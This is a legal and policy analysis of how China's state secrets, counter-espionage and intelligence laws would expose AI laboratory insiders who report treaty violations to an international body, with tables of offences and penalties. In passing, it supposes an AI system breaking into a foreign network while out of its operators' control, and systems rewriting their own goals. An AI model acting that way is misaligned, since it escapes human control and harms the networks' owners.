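# Chinese secrecy, counter-espionage and intelligence laws as barriers to insider reporting on AI

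## The question and the legal background

China's secrecy, counter-espionage and intelligence laws control who may hold sensitive information, punish people who pass it to foreigners, and oblige citizens and organisations to help the security services. The oldest dates from 1988, and the legislature wrote or rewrote the rest between 2014 and 2024. They bind the staff of private technology companies as much as officials. None is specifically about artificial intelligence (AI).

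China's secrecy, counter-espionage and intelligence laws matter to any future agreement limiting advanced AI because such an agreement might depend partly on insider reports. An insider report is a disclosure, by someone who works or worked on an AI project, that the project breaks an international agreement. It would go to a treaty body, the international organisation or secretariat responsible under the agreement for receiving and checking reports. In China, such a disclosure could amount to leaking a state secret or supplying intelligence to foreigners, and anyone who counts on Chinese staff to report violations needs to know how likely that is.

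### What an employee can see

Suppose an agreement capped the computation a developer may use to train a single model, and a laboratory secretly exceeded the cap. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. An analyst with satellite pictures can find the building, its cooling plant and its electrical substation, and estimate how much power it draws. But a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from above as one answering customers' queries with a permitted model.

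Chip records show roughly how much computing power a company has bought, but they miss smuggled and rented chips. Renting is common enough that the US Commerce Department restricted it in November 2026. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* described new rules aimed at Chinese organisations that use advanced processors in overseas data centres without buying them. Inspectors can examine the machines, but only at sites they know of and may enter, and a developer could spread one training run over several sites or halt it before a visit.

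Employees can know these things directly rather than infer them. The engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster knows which model is training, on how many chips and since when. A researcher who tests the model knows what it can do, and a manager may know that the figures sent to the treaty body are false. Much of this exists in writing. *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026), by the law firm Chang Tsi & Partners, reports that under guidance China's Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026, a developer that denies infringing someone's rights must produce records of its training process. The guidance concerns civil disputes, but an insider could describe or copy records of the same kind.

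Insiders can also be mistaken or malicious, and a laboratory that divides its work into compartments may leave each of them knowing only a fragment of it. A treaty body would therefore treat a report as a lead. Inspectors could compare a named site, a date or a job log with power use and chip deliveries. The prospect of reports also deters violations to some extent, since a laboratory planning one would have to trust everyone on the project. This deterrent is weaker if staff have good reason to think they would be imprisoned for reporting.

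Arms control has a precedent for insider reporting from a closed state. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then built a large weapons programme under the cover of civilian institutes. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain during a trip to France, and only then described the programme.

### Societal verification

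Societal verification means that citizens help check that their own governments obey a treaty, alongside the instruments and inspectors of technical verification. The best-known version of the idea comes from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project in 1944 and later led the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists on disarmament. In a 1993 volume on how to reach a world without nuclear weapons, he proposed that the disarmament treaty should require every state to pass a law making it the right and duty of citizens to report violations to an international authority.

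A right to report means the state cannot lawfully punish someone for reporting. A duty to report changes that person's position among colleagues, because they are obeying the country's law and can say so.

Rotblat built on earlier work, including Seymour Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), which discussed "inspection by the people". More recently, officials and researchers have broadened the term to include members of the public who study satellite images or social media for signs of violations. Insider reporting on AI fits Rotblat's narrower sense, which is the one that conflicts with secrecy law.

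The weak point of his proposal is that it asks each government to legislate against its own secrecy, and a government that intends to cheat has the least reason to do that honestly. Such a government could also pass the law and then prosecute the informant for something else. Russia had no such law when the chemist Vil Mirzayanov wrote publicly in 1992 about a secret programme to develop new nerve agents. The authorities arrested him and charged him with disclosing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994.

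### The present state of agreements with China

No published agreement obliges China to limit the development of AI. A Chinese employee today therefore has no international limit whose breach they could report, and no treaty body to report to. There is only a new dialogue between Washington and Beijing and a promise to set up a channel for emergencies.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel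 for SI incidents". (SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms but keeps the word AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, stated that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. It was published hours before the fact sheet, but the fact sheet's AI passage does not contradict it, since the passage contains no limit on AI development and no means of checking one.

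There has been little follow-up. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next dialogue would cover sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

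Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An engineer who saw a weapons project violate the understanding would have no text to check the project against.

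*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reported that both sides had confirmed another round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is uncertain whether that round took place. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. At the Hong Kong forum covered in that article, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, was still urging the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

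Insider reports can reveal what a laboratory or government has decided to withhold. Even a working incident channel between governments would not do this, because it would carry only what one government chose to tell the other, for instance that an AI system that broke into a foreign network was out of control and not under orders.

A treaty that would need such reports is unlikely in the near term. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that "Development is paramount".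 He did allow for restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and a narrow treaty might cover such systems. For now, one can only examine how existing Chinese law would treat a person who reported under such a treaty.

### Who makes and enforces the law

China's parliament, the National People's Congress, has nearly 3,000 members and meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee, which has around 170 members, does most of the legislating between sessions and passed every law in the table below. The committee also ratifies treaties, so the same body would consider both an AI agreement and the changes in Chinese law needed to protect informants.

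The Ministry of State Security (MSS), founded in 1983, is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. It works through departments and bureaus in the provinces and cities, and in national security cases its officers have police powers to investigate, detain and arrest. The MSS is the agency most likely to investigate an insider who reported abroad, and it has its own views about which AI risks matter. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, China Daily reported in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

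The ordinary police come under a separate Ministry of Public Security and handle most other crimes and minor offences. The ministry also includes the immigration service, which issues passports and staffs the border. Prosecutors' offices, called procuratorates, approve arrests and bring cases to court.

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection runs the classification system. It works with ministries on the lists of what to classify, inspects organisations that hold secrets, and advises investigators and courts on whether a leaked document was a state secret. It shares its staff with the office of a Communist Party commission on secrecy, an arrangement Chinese officials describe as one institution with two names.

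### How the legal texts fit together

Laws rank directly below the constitution in China, and only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations that put laws into practice and may not contradict them. Ministries issue lower-ranking rules. The state secrets law defines what kinds of matters officials may classify, and an implementing regulation in force since September 2024 details the procedures that offices must follow.

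The Supreme People's Court issues interpretations of how judges should apply particular articles of a law, and lower courts follow them. In principle an interpretation cannot create an offence, but it can determine what an existing one covers. For example, the Criminal Law makes it a crime to supply "intelligence" to foreign recipients but does not define the word. Judges take the definition from a 2001 interpretation, which determines whether unclassified information counts.

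The court also publishes "opinions", which guide judges but carry less formal force. The September 2026 guidance on AI disputes is an opinion with 24 articles. Chang Tsi & Partners stress that it creates no new rights or forms of liability and relies on existing statutes such as the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law. China has no dedicated AI statute, although the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, as The Free Press Journal reported. Until a statute provides otherwise, an AI researcher who discloses a violation falls under the same general secrecy and security laws as anybody else.

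This ranking also limits what officials could promise under a treaty. Only a law can create a crime. If a ministry promised not to pursue informants, the crime would still exist, and another agency or a later minister could pursue them for it.

Chinese law also separates administrative penalties from crimes. The police or a state security bureau can impose an administrative penalty without a trial. The penalty may be a warning, a fine or detention, usually for up to 15 days, and the person can challenge it afterwards before a higher office or in court. Criminal punishment requires a prosecution and a conviction, and sentences can range from months to life imprisonment, or death for the gravest offences against national security. The same act can be treated as an administrative offence or a crime, depending on how serious the authorities judge it to be. An employer or the Party can add discipline,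 including dismissal. Counts of convictions therefore understate the risk, because a researcher could be detained for two weeks and lose their career without any court judgment.

### The laws in order of date

| Law | Adopted | In force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | 5 September 1988 | 1 May 1989 | Classification and protection of state secrets |
| State Secrets Law, first revision | 29 April 2010 | 1 October 2010 | Updated the system for computers and networks |
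| Counter-Espionage Law | 1 November 2014 | Same day | Replaced the State Security Law of 1993 |
| National Security Law | 1 July 2015 | Same day | Broad definition of national security and general duties |
| National Intelligence Law | 27 June 2017 | 28 June 2017 | Powers of intelligence agencies and duties to assist them |
| Data Security Law | 10 June 2021 | 1 September 2021 | Protection of data and its transfer abroad |
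| Counter-Espionage Law, revision | 26 April 2023 | 1 July 2023 | Wider definition of espionage |
| State Secrets Law, second revision | 27 February 2024 | 1 May 2024 | Added provisions on work secrets, which are sensitive but unclassified |

The Criminal Law, which dates from 1979 and took its present form in 1997, stands behind all of these and supplies the prison sentences.

### The questions to answer

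Someone who has to judge whether a particular report could come from China can take the questions in this order:

1. Is the information a state secret, a work secret, or unpublished matter that a court could still treat as intelligence?
2. Which offence would the report be, and does it matter that the recipient is a treaty body and not a foreign government?
3. Which colleagues, employers and online platforms would have to help the security services find the person?
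4. Could the person leave mainland China first?
5. Does any domestic channel accept such a report, and does any law protect the person who makes it?
6. How have the authorities used these laws in practice, and against whom?
7. Which of the answers could a treaty change, and which would need new Chinese legislation?

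## Deciding whether the information is secret

Under Chinese law, a fact about an AI project is a state secret when it bears on national security and someone with the proper authority has classified it. An engineer can't be sure that an unmarked training log isn't secret, even though secret material should in principle be marked. The secrecy administration can decide after a leak whether the log is secret, and it may rely on lists that it need not publish.

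### The definition and the seven categories

The current secrecy law is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, still listed it as the latest version when it updated its Japanese translation in March 2026. Article 2 defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests, that have been identified as such through legal procedures, and that only a limited group may know for a given period. On this wording, a document that nobody has classified is not yet a state secret, even if its leak would harm the country.

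Article 13 lists the fields in which state secrets can arise:

1. major decisions on state affairs
2. national defence and the armed forces
3. diplomacy and foreign affairs, and matters that China has undertaken to outside parties to keep confidential
4. economic and social development
5. science and technology
6. the protection of state security and the investigation of crimes
7. other matters that the national secrecy administration determines

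Political parties' secrets also count if they meet the same test, that a leak could harm China's security and interests in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or a similar field. The list of categories is circular, because each entry covers "secret" matters in its field without explaining what makes them secret. AI most obviously falls under science and technology, but a model built for the army or the police would fit other categories too. The categories therefore exclude almost nothing that a laboratory does.

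Under the third category, an AI agreement could itself create Chinese state secrets. If it required governments to exchange figures on large training runs and keep each other's figures confidential, the foreign figures China received could become state secrets. A Chinese laboratory's own figures would not become secret in this way unless the agreement also required China to keep them confidential.

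In 2015 the science ministry and the secrecy administration issued separate, more specific provisions on secrecy in science and technology. They tell officials to classify a technology if a leak could weaken defence or public security, reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term development, or damage the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations. They exclude technology that is already public in China or abroad. An official could apply the competitiveness ground to most of a leading laboratory's unpublished methods. The last ground is a problem for insider reports, because evidence that China had broken an agreement would damage its reputation.

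### Levels, terms and the power to classify

Articles 14, 17 and 20 set the secrecy levels, the bodies that may assign them and the usual maximum secrecy periods. Translators differ over the English names for the levels, so the Chinese names are included here.

| Level | Expected harm from a leak | Usual maximum term | Who may classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (*juemi*) | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and units they authorise |
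| Secret (*jimi*) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus authorities of larger cities and units they authorise |
| Confidential (*mimi*) | Harm | 10 years | The same as for secret |

Officials can set a condition for declassification instead of a date, and they can extend a term before it expires. Even the shortest of the maximum terms would outlast the commercial life of any present AI model. Someone who left a laboratory years ago may therefore know secrets that are still classified, even if the project has ended.

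The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's classification rules (2025), in force since 1 May 2025, set out the detailed procedure. The employee handling a matter proposes a secrecy level, a term and the group of people who may know the information. A responsible person, normally the head of the organisation or someone the head has designated, approves the proposal. The file must name both people and give the legal basis. They then mark the document with the level, a star and the term, or notify the permitted readers in writing if marking is impractical.

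Classifiers must use the level set in the catalogue for their field. The secrecy administration, alone or with the relevant ministry, writes each catalogue, which gives the level, maximum term and permitted readers for each kind of secret. Since September 2024, bodies with classification authority have also had to list the secret matters they produce, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

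The Ministry of Natural Resources' published catalogue for surveying and mapping (2020) classifies information largely by numerical thresholds. Parameters for converting between national and local coordinate systems are secret if they are accurate to better than 10 centimetres. Gravity data above a stated resolution and precision are also secret, as are the algorithms that the state uses to disguise sensitive map data. An AI catalogue could also use thresholds, for example by classifying training runs above a given size.

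Such a catalogue might already exist without outsiders knowing. Article 15 requires officials to announce catalogues only "within a relevant range", and the 2025 rules let them classify a catalogue's contents. Officials have withheld some entries even from the published mapping catalogue. The absence of a public AI catalogue is therefore weak evidence that AI work is unclassified.

A private laboratory has no power of its own to create state secrets and usually acquires them through a contract. Under Article 18, an organisation that works on a matter someone else has classified must classify the secrets its work produces at the same level, and the 2025 rules let it do so without classification authority. A company adapting a model for a classified military system would therefore classify its own test reports. But it should not classify material that does not summarise, compile or elaborate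 the secret content.

Government bodies can also delegate the power to classify to an organisation that does secret work for them, or to one that often produces secrets, which the rules define as an average of at least six new secret matters a year over the past three years. The delegation normally lasts no more than five years. An organisation that produces something listed in a catalogue but lacks the power to classify it must protect it at once and ask a higher body to decide. Until that decision, its staff would be treating the document as secret before it had been classified.

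Article 29 of the 2025 rules lists what officials may not classify:

- matters that the public needs to know widely or take part in
- work secrets, trade secrets and private personal matters
- matters already lawfully public, or whose spread nobody can control
- matters that laws, regulations or state provisions require to be public

The State Council's implementing regulation (国务院, 2024) repeats the last of these limits. Neither list stops an official from classifying evidence of wrongdoing. In the United States, the executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law. In China, a training run could in principle breach an agreement and still be a properly classified secret.

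### Disputed and combined information

If an organisation is unsure whether something is secret, or others dispute it, Article 25 gives the decision to the national or provincial secrecy administration. The article provides this procedure only for organisations. An engineer who wanted a ruling before contacting a treaty body would have to ask through their employer, and asking would reveal their interest in the document.

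Under Article 36, data that are harmless separately can become a state secret when someone combines them. The 2010 law had no such provision. Morrison Foerster, a US law firm, highlighted the change for its clients in *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* (2024), because a company could assemble a secret from ordinary business records. The 2025 rules extend this to data that no catalogue mentions. If combined data reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the general tests of harm, the holder must protect them and refer the matter to the central body in charge of the field. The rules give no figure for precision or scale.

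The obvious example in AI is computing capacity. The electricity use of one data centre or the delivery of one batch of chips may be commonplace information. But a table of every large cluster in the country, with its chips, location and main users, would show how much computing power China could use for military work. An insider reporting on one training run would need far less information, so this rule is less of a threat to them than to an informant who copies a whole database.

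### Determination during a leak investigation

To find out whether leaked material was a state secret, and at what level, investigators must ask the national or provincial secrecy administration under Article 53. This usually happens after the disclosure, when the person may already be in custody. The secrecy administration's measures on leak cases, in force since 2018, put the content and level of the leaked secret first among the facts to establish. They also treat a secret as leaked if it passes beyond its permitted readers, unless it can be proved that no unauthorised person learned it. An informant who uploaded a file to a treaty body therefore could not easily use the defence that nobody had opened it.

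On paper, the administration only confirms whether information was already secret. Article 2 requires a legal procedure for classifying information, and the 2025 rules require a written record of that procedure. Article 58 of the law also provides for discipline when an organisation fails to classify something it should have classified and serious consequences follow. This provision would make little sense if such information became secret automatically.

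In practice this protection is weak. The body that gives the opinion also helps to write the catalogues, so it can match an unmarked document to an entry that the accused has never seen. The missing mark is also not a defence by itself. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation, a person who supplies foreigners with an unmarked item commits the offence of supplying state secrets if they knew or should have known that the item concerned national security.

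The timing of classification was disputed in at least one known case. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database of Chinese oil wells that he had helped a US company buy. His supporters said officials had classified the data only after the sale. The CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, concluded in *National People's Congress Standing Committee Issues Revised State Secrets Law* (2010) that officials had wide latitude to declare almost any matter of public concern a state secret.

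Xue's case and the commission's assessment both predate the 2025 rules, whose stricter record-keeping should make an invented classification harder to defend inside the bureaucracy. The rules provide for disciplining officials who classify too much or too little, but only if the consequences are serious. Officials probably still have more to fear from a leak than from overclassifying. The Henan provincial government's secrecy measures (2025), for instance, make secrecy work part of annual staff appraisals, where a leak is easier to notice than an unnecessary classification. Anyone assessing an insider report should assume that the administration could find unpublished AI material to be secret if it came from a state project or resembled a catalogue entry. Such a finding would be much harder to justify for material the laboratory had already published.

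A finding that the material was not a state secret would not end the danger, because a court could still treat it as intelligence.

### Work secrets

Work secrets are sensitive official information below the level of state secrets. The idea is older than the 2024 law, but its inclusion there caused much of the alarm about the revision. NPC Observer, a website that tracks China's legislature, has compared the texts to show how the provision changed.

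The draft of October 2023 covered matters that an organisation produced or obtained in performing its functions, if a leak would hinder those functions or harm national security or the public interest. It required organisations to designate such matters formally as work secrets. The final Article 64 omits the specific harms and the duty to designate. It covers information whose leak would have "certain adverse effects", and requires organisations to protect it under separate management measures still to come.

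Two legislative committee reports, translated by Geotechnopolit in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* (2024), partly explain this. Some legislators, local authorities and experts had argued that work secrets were common in practice and needed regulation. Others then pointed out that work secrets were not state secrets and should have their own rules. No national measures under Article 64 appear to have been published since. The test is therefore looser than in the draft, and an employee has no public national standard to check a document against.

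Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, called this article "the most problematic" part of the revision in a CNBC story carried by NBC Chicago. He said individual departments might apply the label too eagerly, and that the article limits the public's right to know and exposes people to potential liability. WilmerHale, a US law firm, argued in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the vague definition of state secrets, which the revision left in place, gives the government discretion over whom to prosecute. It also argued that writing Party leadership into the law further blurs the line between Party and state.

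Others thought the reaction excessive. Geotechnopolit compared work secrets to "controlled unclassified information" in the United States, which officials must protect, and noted that China's Civil Servant Law of 2005 already obliged officials to keep work secrets. On this view, the legislature used general wording to leave room for later rules, not to give the security services new powers. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* described most of the revision as modernisation, though it too found work secrets poorly defined. Daum himself said that many changes were updates for new technology and style.

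The disagreement is largely about who must obey Article 64. It imposes duties on "organs and units", which the law defines as state bodies and organisations involved with state secrets. In *Message from the Revisions to the Law on Guarding State Secrets*, the Chinese firm Global Law Office called the revisions relatively insubstantial and added that most foreign-invested companies were unlikely to be such units because of how China reviews foreign investment. The narrower reading fits the text better. Article 64 does not turn an ordinary private company's internal records into work secrets.

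That is less comforting for a Chinese AI laboratory than for a foreign manufacturer. A laboratory with a classified government contract is involved with state secrets and may well count as a unit. One without such a contract may still receive a ministry's unpublished plans or test requirements, which the ministry must protect and will probably cover in a confidentiality agreement. A reading that protects foreign companies, which mostly worry about breaking the law by accident, also gives little help to an informant who deliberately sends information abroad.

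### Information from an AI laboratory

Chinese officials have linked AI to secrecy in general terms. When the law passed in 2024, the head of the secrecy administration said in an interview, translated by Geotechnopolit, that AI was among the technologies that placed higher demands on secrecy work. Ren Kai wrote in the secrecy outlet Baomi Guan (2026) that secrecy work must extend as far as national security does. Party study materials already include AI in national security. These statements suggest that officials will be receptive to classifying AI work, but they do not classify any model or training run.

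**Compute use.** Job logs show which chips ran, for how long and for whom. For a purely commercial model, they probably start as trade secrets. The case for classifying them is much stronger if the cluster also serves the military or the security services, because the logs would then show when a secret project was running and on what scale. A treaty body would especially want to hear about a laboratory that exceeded a treaty limit because the government ordered it to, but those logs would probably be classified, since the order itself could be classified and the logs would record its execution.

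**Model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The market regulator's draft trade-secret rules (2025) listed algorithms, data and computer programs among the technical information that can qualify as a trade secret. The final rules took effect on 1 June 2026, according to the translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Article 29 bans classifying trade secrets, but the boundary between trade secrets and state secrets is not firm. The 2020 rule on the scope of mapping secrets includes harm to China's core technological level and to intellectual property protection as grounds for the lowest classification. Rules from 2010 require enterprises owned by the central government to treat commercial information as a state secret if it falls within the scope of state secrets. A future AI catalogue could likewise cover the weights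 of the most capable models. Weights that a company has lawfully released for anyone to download should be safe from classification, but their unpublished training records would not be.

**Evaluation results.** A finding that a model can break into power grids or help design a weapon bears directly on national security, especially if a state body commissioned the test, while a poor score on a mathematics test is of little interest to a secrecy official. The police and state security bodies can classify material within their own work, so results produced for them could be secret from the start. Results that a company sends to a civilian regulator may become the regulator's work secrets. Article 64 does not clearly extend that status to the company's own copy, and the missing management measures would be the natural place to settle this.

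The law is clearest on state contracts. Under Article 41, companies engaged in weapons research and production, or in building classified information systems, need official approval and a secrecy qualification. Article 42 requires the client to sign a secrecy agreement with the company. The 2025 rules also tell organisations to mark the secret elements of research projects and purchases where these can be separated from the rest, so some staff will have been told exactly what they may not disclose. If a company supplies a city government with a customer-service chatbot, however, the contract's price and purpose may be in a public tender, and the unpublished details would more likely be work secrets or trade secrets than state secrets.

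## Deciding which offence a report would be

A Chinese employee who sent a treaty body unpublished details of a secret training run would most likely commit the crime in Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which punishes supplying state secrets or intelligence to a recipient outside the border. The basic sentence is five to ten years in prison. If the details are intelligence and not a state secret, the maximum is five years unless the disclosure did serious harm. The recipient can affect the sentence as much as the content does. Working for a foreign spy agency usually carries ten years to life, while leaking a state secret without a foreign recipient carries at most seven years.

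### How the law defines espionage

Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lists six kinds of espionage:

1. activities endangering national security by an espionage organisation or its agent, or by anyone it instigates, funds or colludes with
2. joining an espionage organisation, accepting a task from it or its agent, or going over to it
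3. stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, or other documents, data, materials and items related to national security and interests, where the foreign party is not an espionage organisation (this item also covers turning state personnel against the country)
4. cyberattacks on state organs, bodies that handle secrets or critical infrastructure, by or with an espionage organisation
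5. pointing out targets to an enemy
6. other espionage activities

A report to a treaty body would come under the item on ordinary foreign parties. In the 2014 law, that item protected only state secrets and intelligence. The current law adds other documents, data, materials and items. The official English translation limits these to ones related to "national security or interests", but the Chinese text of Article 4 joins the two with *he*, which means "and". On a strict reading, such a document must relate to both. That might exclude papers that merely embarrass an official, but probably not evidence that China had broken a security agreement.

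The MSS decides which bodies are espionage organisations and who their agents are, under 2017 rules that the State Council wrote to implement the 2014 law. Mondaq's *Data Protection And Cybersecurity Alert* (2023) reported that these rules were still in effect when the revised law came into force. Japan's foreign ministry has warned that it is unclear which organisations and people qualify.

A treaty body that China had joined would not easily fit the description of an espionage organisation. China Daily (2015), explaining the criminal offence, described such organisations as mainly bodies that foreign governments set up to penetrate Chinese institutions, obtain secrets and carry out subversion. Individual officials pose the greater risk, because the 2017 rules treat people as agents of a spy agency if it instructs, commissions or pays them to endanger China's security. In 1999 US officials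 acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover in United Nations weapons inspection teams in Iraq. If an official of the treaty body secretly worked for an intelligence service, an informant who carried out that official's requests could face the heavier espionage charge. Prosecutors should then have to prove that the informant knew about the connection, but a court might infer that knowledge from secret meetings or payments.

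### Treaty bodies, regulators, journalists and researchers

Almost any recipient outside mainland China counts as a foreign party. The Counter-Espionage Law covers institutions, organisations and individuals outside the border. It has no exception for bodies China belongs to, so a treaty body in Geneva would count even if China had helped to found it.

The 2017 rules count the local branches of foreign organisations as foreign, so opening an office in Beijing would not change this. The rules also count people who live in China without Chinese nationality as foreign. Handing a file to a visiting foreign inspector, or to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory, is therefore legally similar to emailing it abroad.

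A regulator abroad, such as the US Commerce Department, is a foreign institution, and sending it data can also breach the Data Security Law. A foreign correspondent in Beijing is a foreign individual, and a newspaper in Hong Kong is outside the border. A mainland newspaper is domestic, so an employee who gave it a state secret would normally face the lesser charge of leaking.

Foreign universities and non-governmental organisations also count as foreign recipients. In April 2023, Chinese media publicised the case of a man named Li, who ran a Shenzhen consultancy that audited supply chains for foreign companies. According to an account posted by the Institute of Metal Research in Shenyang, a foreign non-governmental organisation hired the consultancy and asked for increasingly detailed checks for forced labour connected with Xinjiang. The account accused the organisation of gathering material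 for sanctions and criticised Li for continuing after he realised this. The checks concerned factories and their workers, not conventional military secrets. A research group that collected evidence of Chinese treaty violations for foreign governments could expect similar accusations.

### Collusion and illegal provision

Under the Counter-Espionage Law, a Chinese person who gives material to an ordinary foreign organisation commits espionage only if that organisation instigated or funded the act, or if the two colluded. The 2017 rules recognise three forms of collusion in espionage that endangers national security:

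- planning or carrying it out together with a foreign party
- accepting a foreign party's money or instructions to do it
- establishing contact with a foreign party and obtaining its support or help to do it

The State Council's *Detailed Rules for Implementing the State Security Law* (1994) used nearly the same words, so this broad idea of collusion is over thirty years old.

An informant who answered a treaty body's follow-up questions could easily meet this test. Someone who made one anonymous upload would have a better argument that they did not, since the treaty body had neither asked for the document nor helped to obtain it. The design of the reporting channel could weaken that argument, because prosecutors might treat an encrypted submission tool as help, a published list of wanted evidence as instigation, and a reward as funding. The definition is also circular, because it explains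 collusion in espionage by referring to espionage.

Article 111 of the Criminal Law applies to anyone who illegally provides state secrets or intelligence to a foreign recipient, even without collusion, so a single unsolicited email is enough. In this respect the crime is wider than the administrative definition.

Neither law defines what makes providing information illegal. For state secrets the answer is fairly clear, because organisations may give them to foreign parties only under state procedures, and an individual employee has no comparable procedure. For unclassified material, "illegally" presumably means without permission from whoever controls the information. An engineer who learned the facts lawfully at work can still provide them illegally, because the crime does not require theft, payment or a wish to harm China.

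### The crimes and their penalties

Article 110, on espionage, has the same elements and penalties in the 1997 text collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Intelligence-Related Legal Documents* as in a September 2024 copy of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*. The main offences are:

| Article | Conduct | Basic sentence | Other ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Joining an espionage organisation, accepting its task, or pointing out targets to an enemy | 10 years to life | 3 to 10 years if relatively minor |
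| 111 | Stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets or intelligence for a foreign party | 5 to 10 years | Up to 5 years if relatively minor; 10 years to life if especially serious |
| 282 | Obtaining state secrets by theft, spying or purchase | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years if serious |
| 282 | Holding top secret or secret material and refusing to explain its source and purpose | Up to 3 years | None |
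| 398 | Leaking state secrets, deliberately or through negligence, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years if especially serious |
| 219-1 | Stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing trade secrets for a foreign party | Up to 5 years, a fine, or both | 5 years or more, and a fine, if serious |

Article 113 allows the death penalty for offences under Articles 110 and 111 if the harm to the country and people is especially grave and the circumstances are especially vile. Military personnel who supply military secrets abroad commit a separate offence under Article 431, which also allows the death penalty.

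Article 282 matters for someone caught before sending anything. An engineer found with secret files must explain where they came from and what they were for. Refusing is a crime, but saying that the files were for a treaty body would be evidence that the engineer was preparing a more serious crime.

Article 398 mainly addresses state functionaries, but courts can also apply it to other people. It covers only state secrets, so an employee who told a friend in China about an unclassified training run would not commit this offence, even if a court would have treated the same information as "intelligence" if the employee had sent it abroad.

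Article 219-1, which the legislature added in an amendment that took effect in March 2021, could apply to a report about a purely commercial project. For ordinary trade-secret theft, China Services Info's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025) lists a loss or illegal gain above 300,000 yuan (about $41,000) as one test of whether a case is serious. The basic offence under Article 219-1 requires no minimum loss. However, a trade secret must have commercial value, and the fact that a laboratory exceeded a treaty limit may have none. An informant could reduce the risk under Article 219-1 by leaving out code, weights and training methods, but the risk under Article 111 would remain.

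Chinese citizens remain liable after moving abroad. The Criminal Law applies to them if they commit these crimes in other countries, so someone who reports years after emigrating could still be prosecuted if they return.

### Intelligence and unmarked material

The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), in force since January 2001, defines "intelligence" in Article 111 as matters that bear on national security and interests and are either not yet public or, under relevant regulations, should not be made public. The matters do not have to be classified, and there is no catalogue of them for an employee to check.

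At the time, some observers linked the interpretation to *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of purported internal Party documents on the 1989 crackdown that had just appeared in the United States. CBS News reported that a court spokesman denied any link. The court had adopted the interpretation in November 2000, before the book came out, which supports his denial.

The definition can cover commercial and technical work. According to Dui Hua, a US human rights group, the authorities treated 15 geological reports as intelligence in the case of Xue Feng, an American geologist imprisoned over Chinese oil data. An unpublished log from an advanced AI model could also qualify if the court accepted that the model mattered to national security. This would be much easier to argue for a model that could attack computer networks than for one that answers questions about parcel deliveries.

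The charge for unmarked material can rise from supplying intelligence to supplying state secrets, depending on what the person knew or should have known about its sensitivity. A secrecy agreement, security training or a restricted server could each help show what an engineer should have known.

The court then ties sentences to the level and number of items:

| Material supplied to a foreign party | Sentence |
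|---|---|
| Any top secret item, three or more secret items, or anything that did especially serious harm | 10 years to life |
| One or two secret items, three or more confidential items, or anything else that did serious harm | 5 to 10 years |
| One or two confidential items, or intelligence | Up to 5 years, or a penalty without imprisonment such as supervision in the community |

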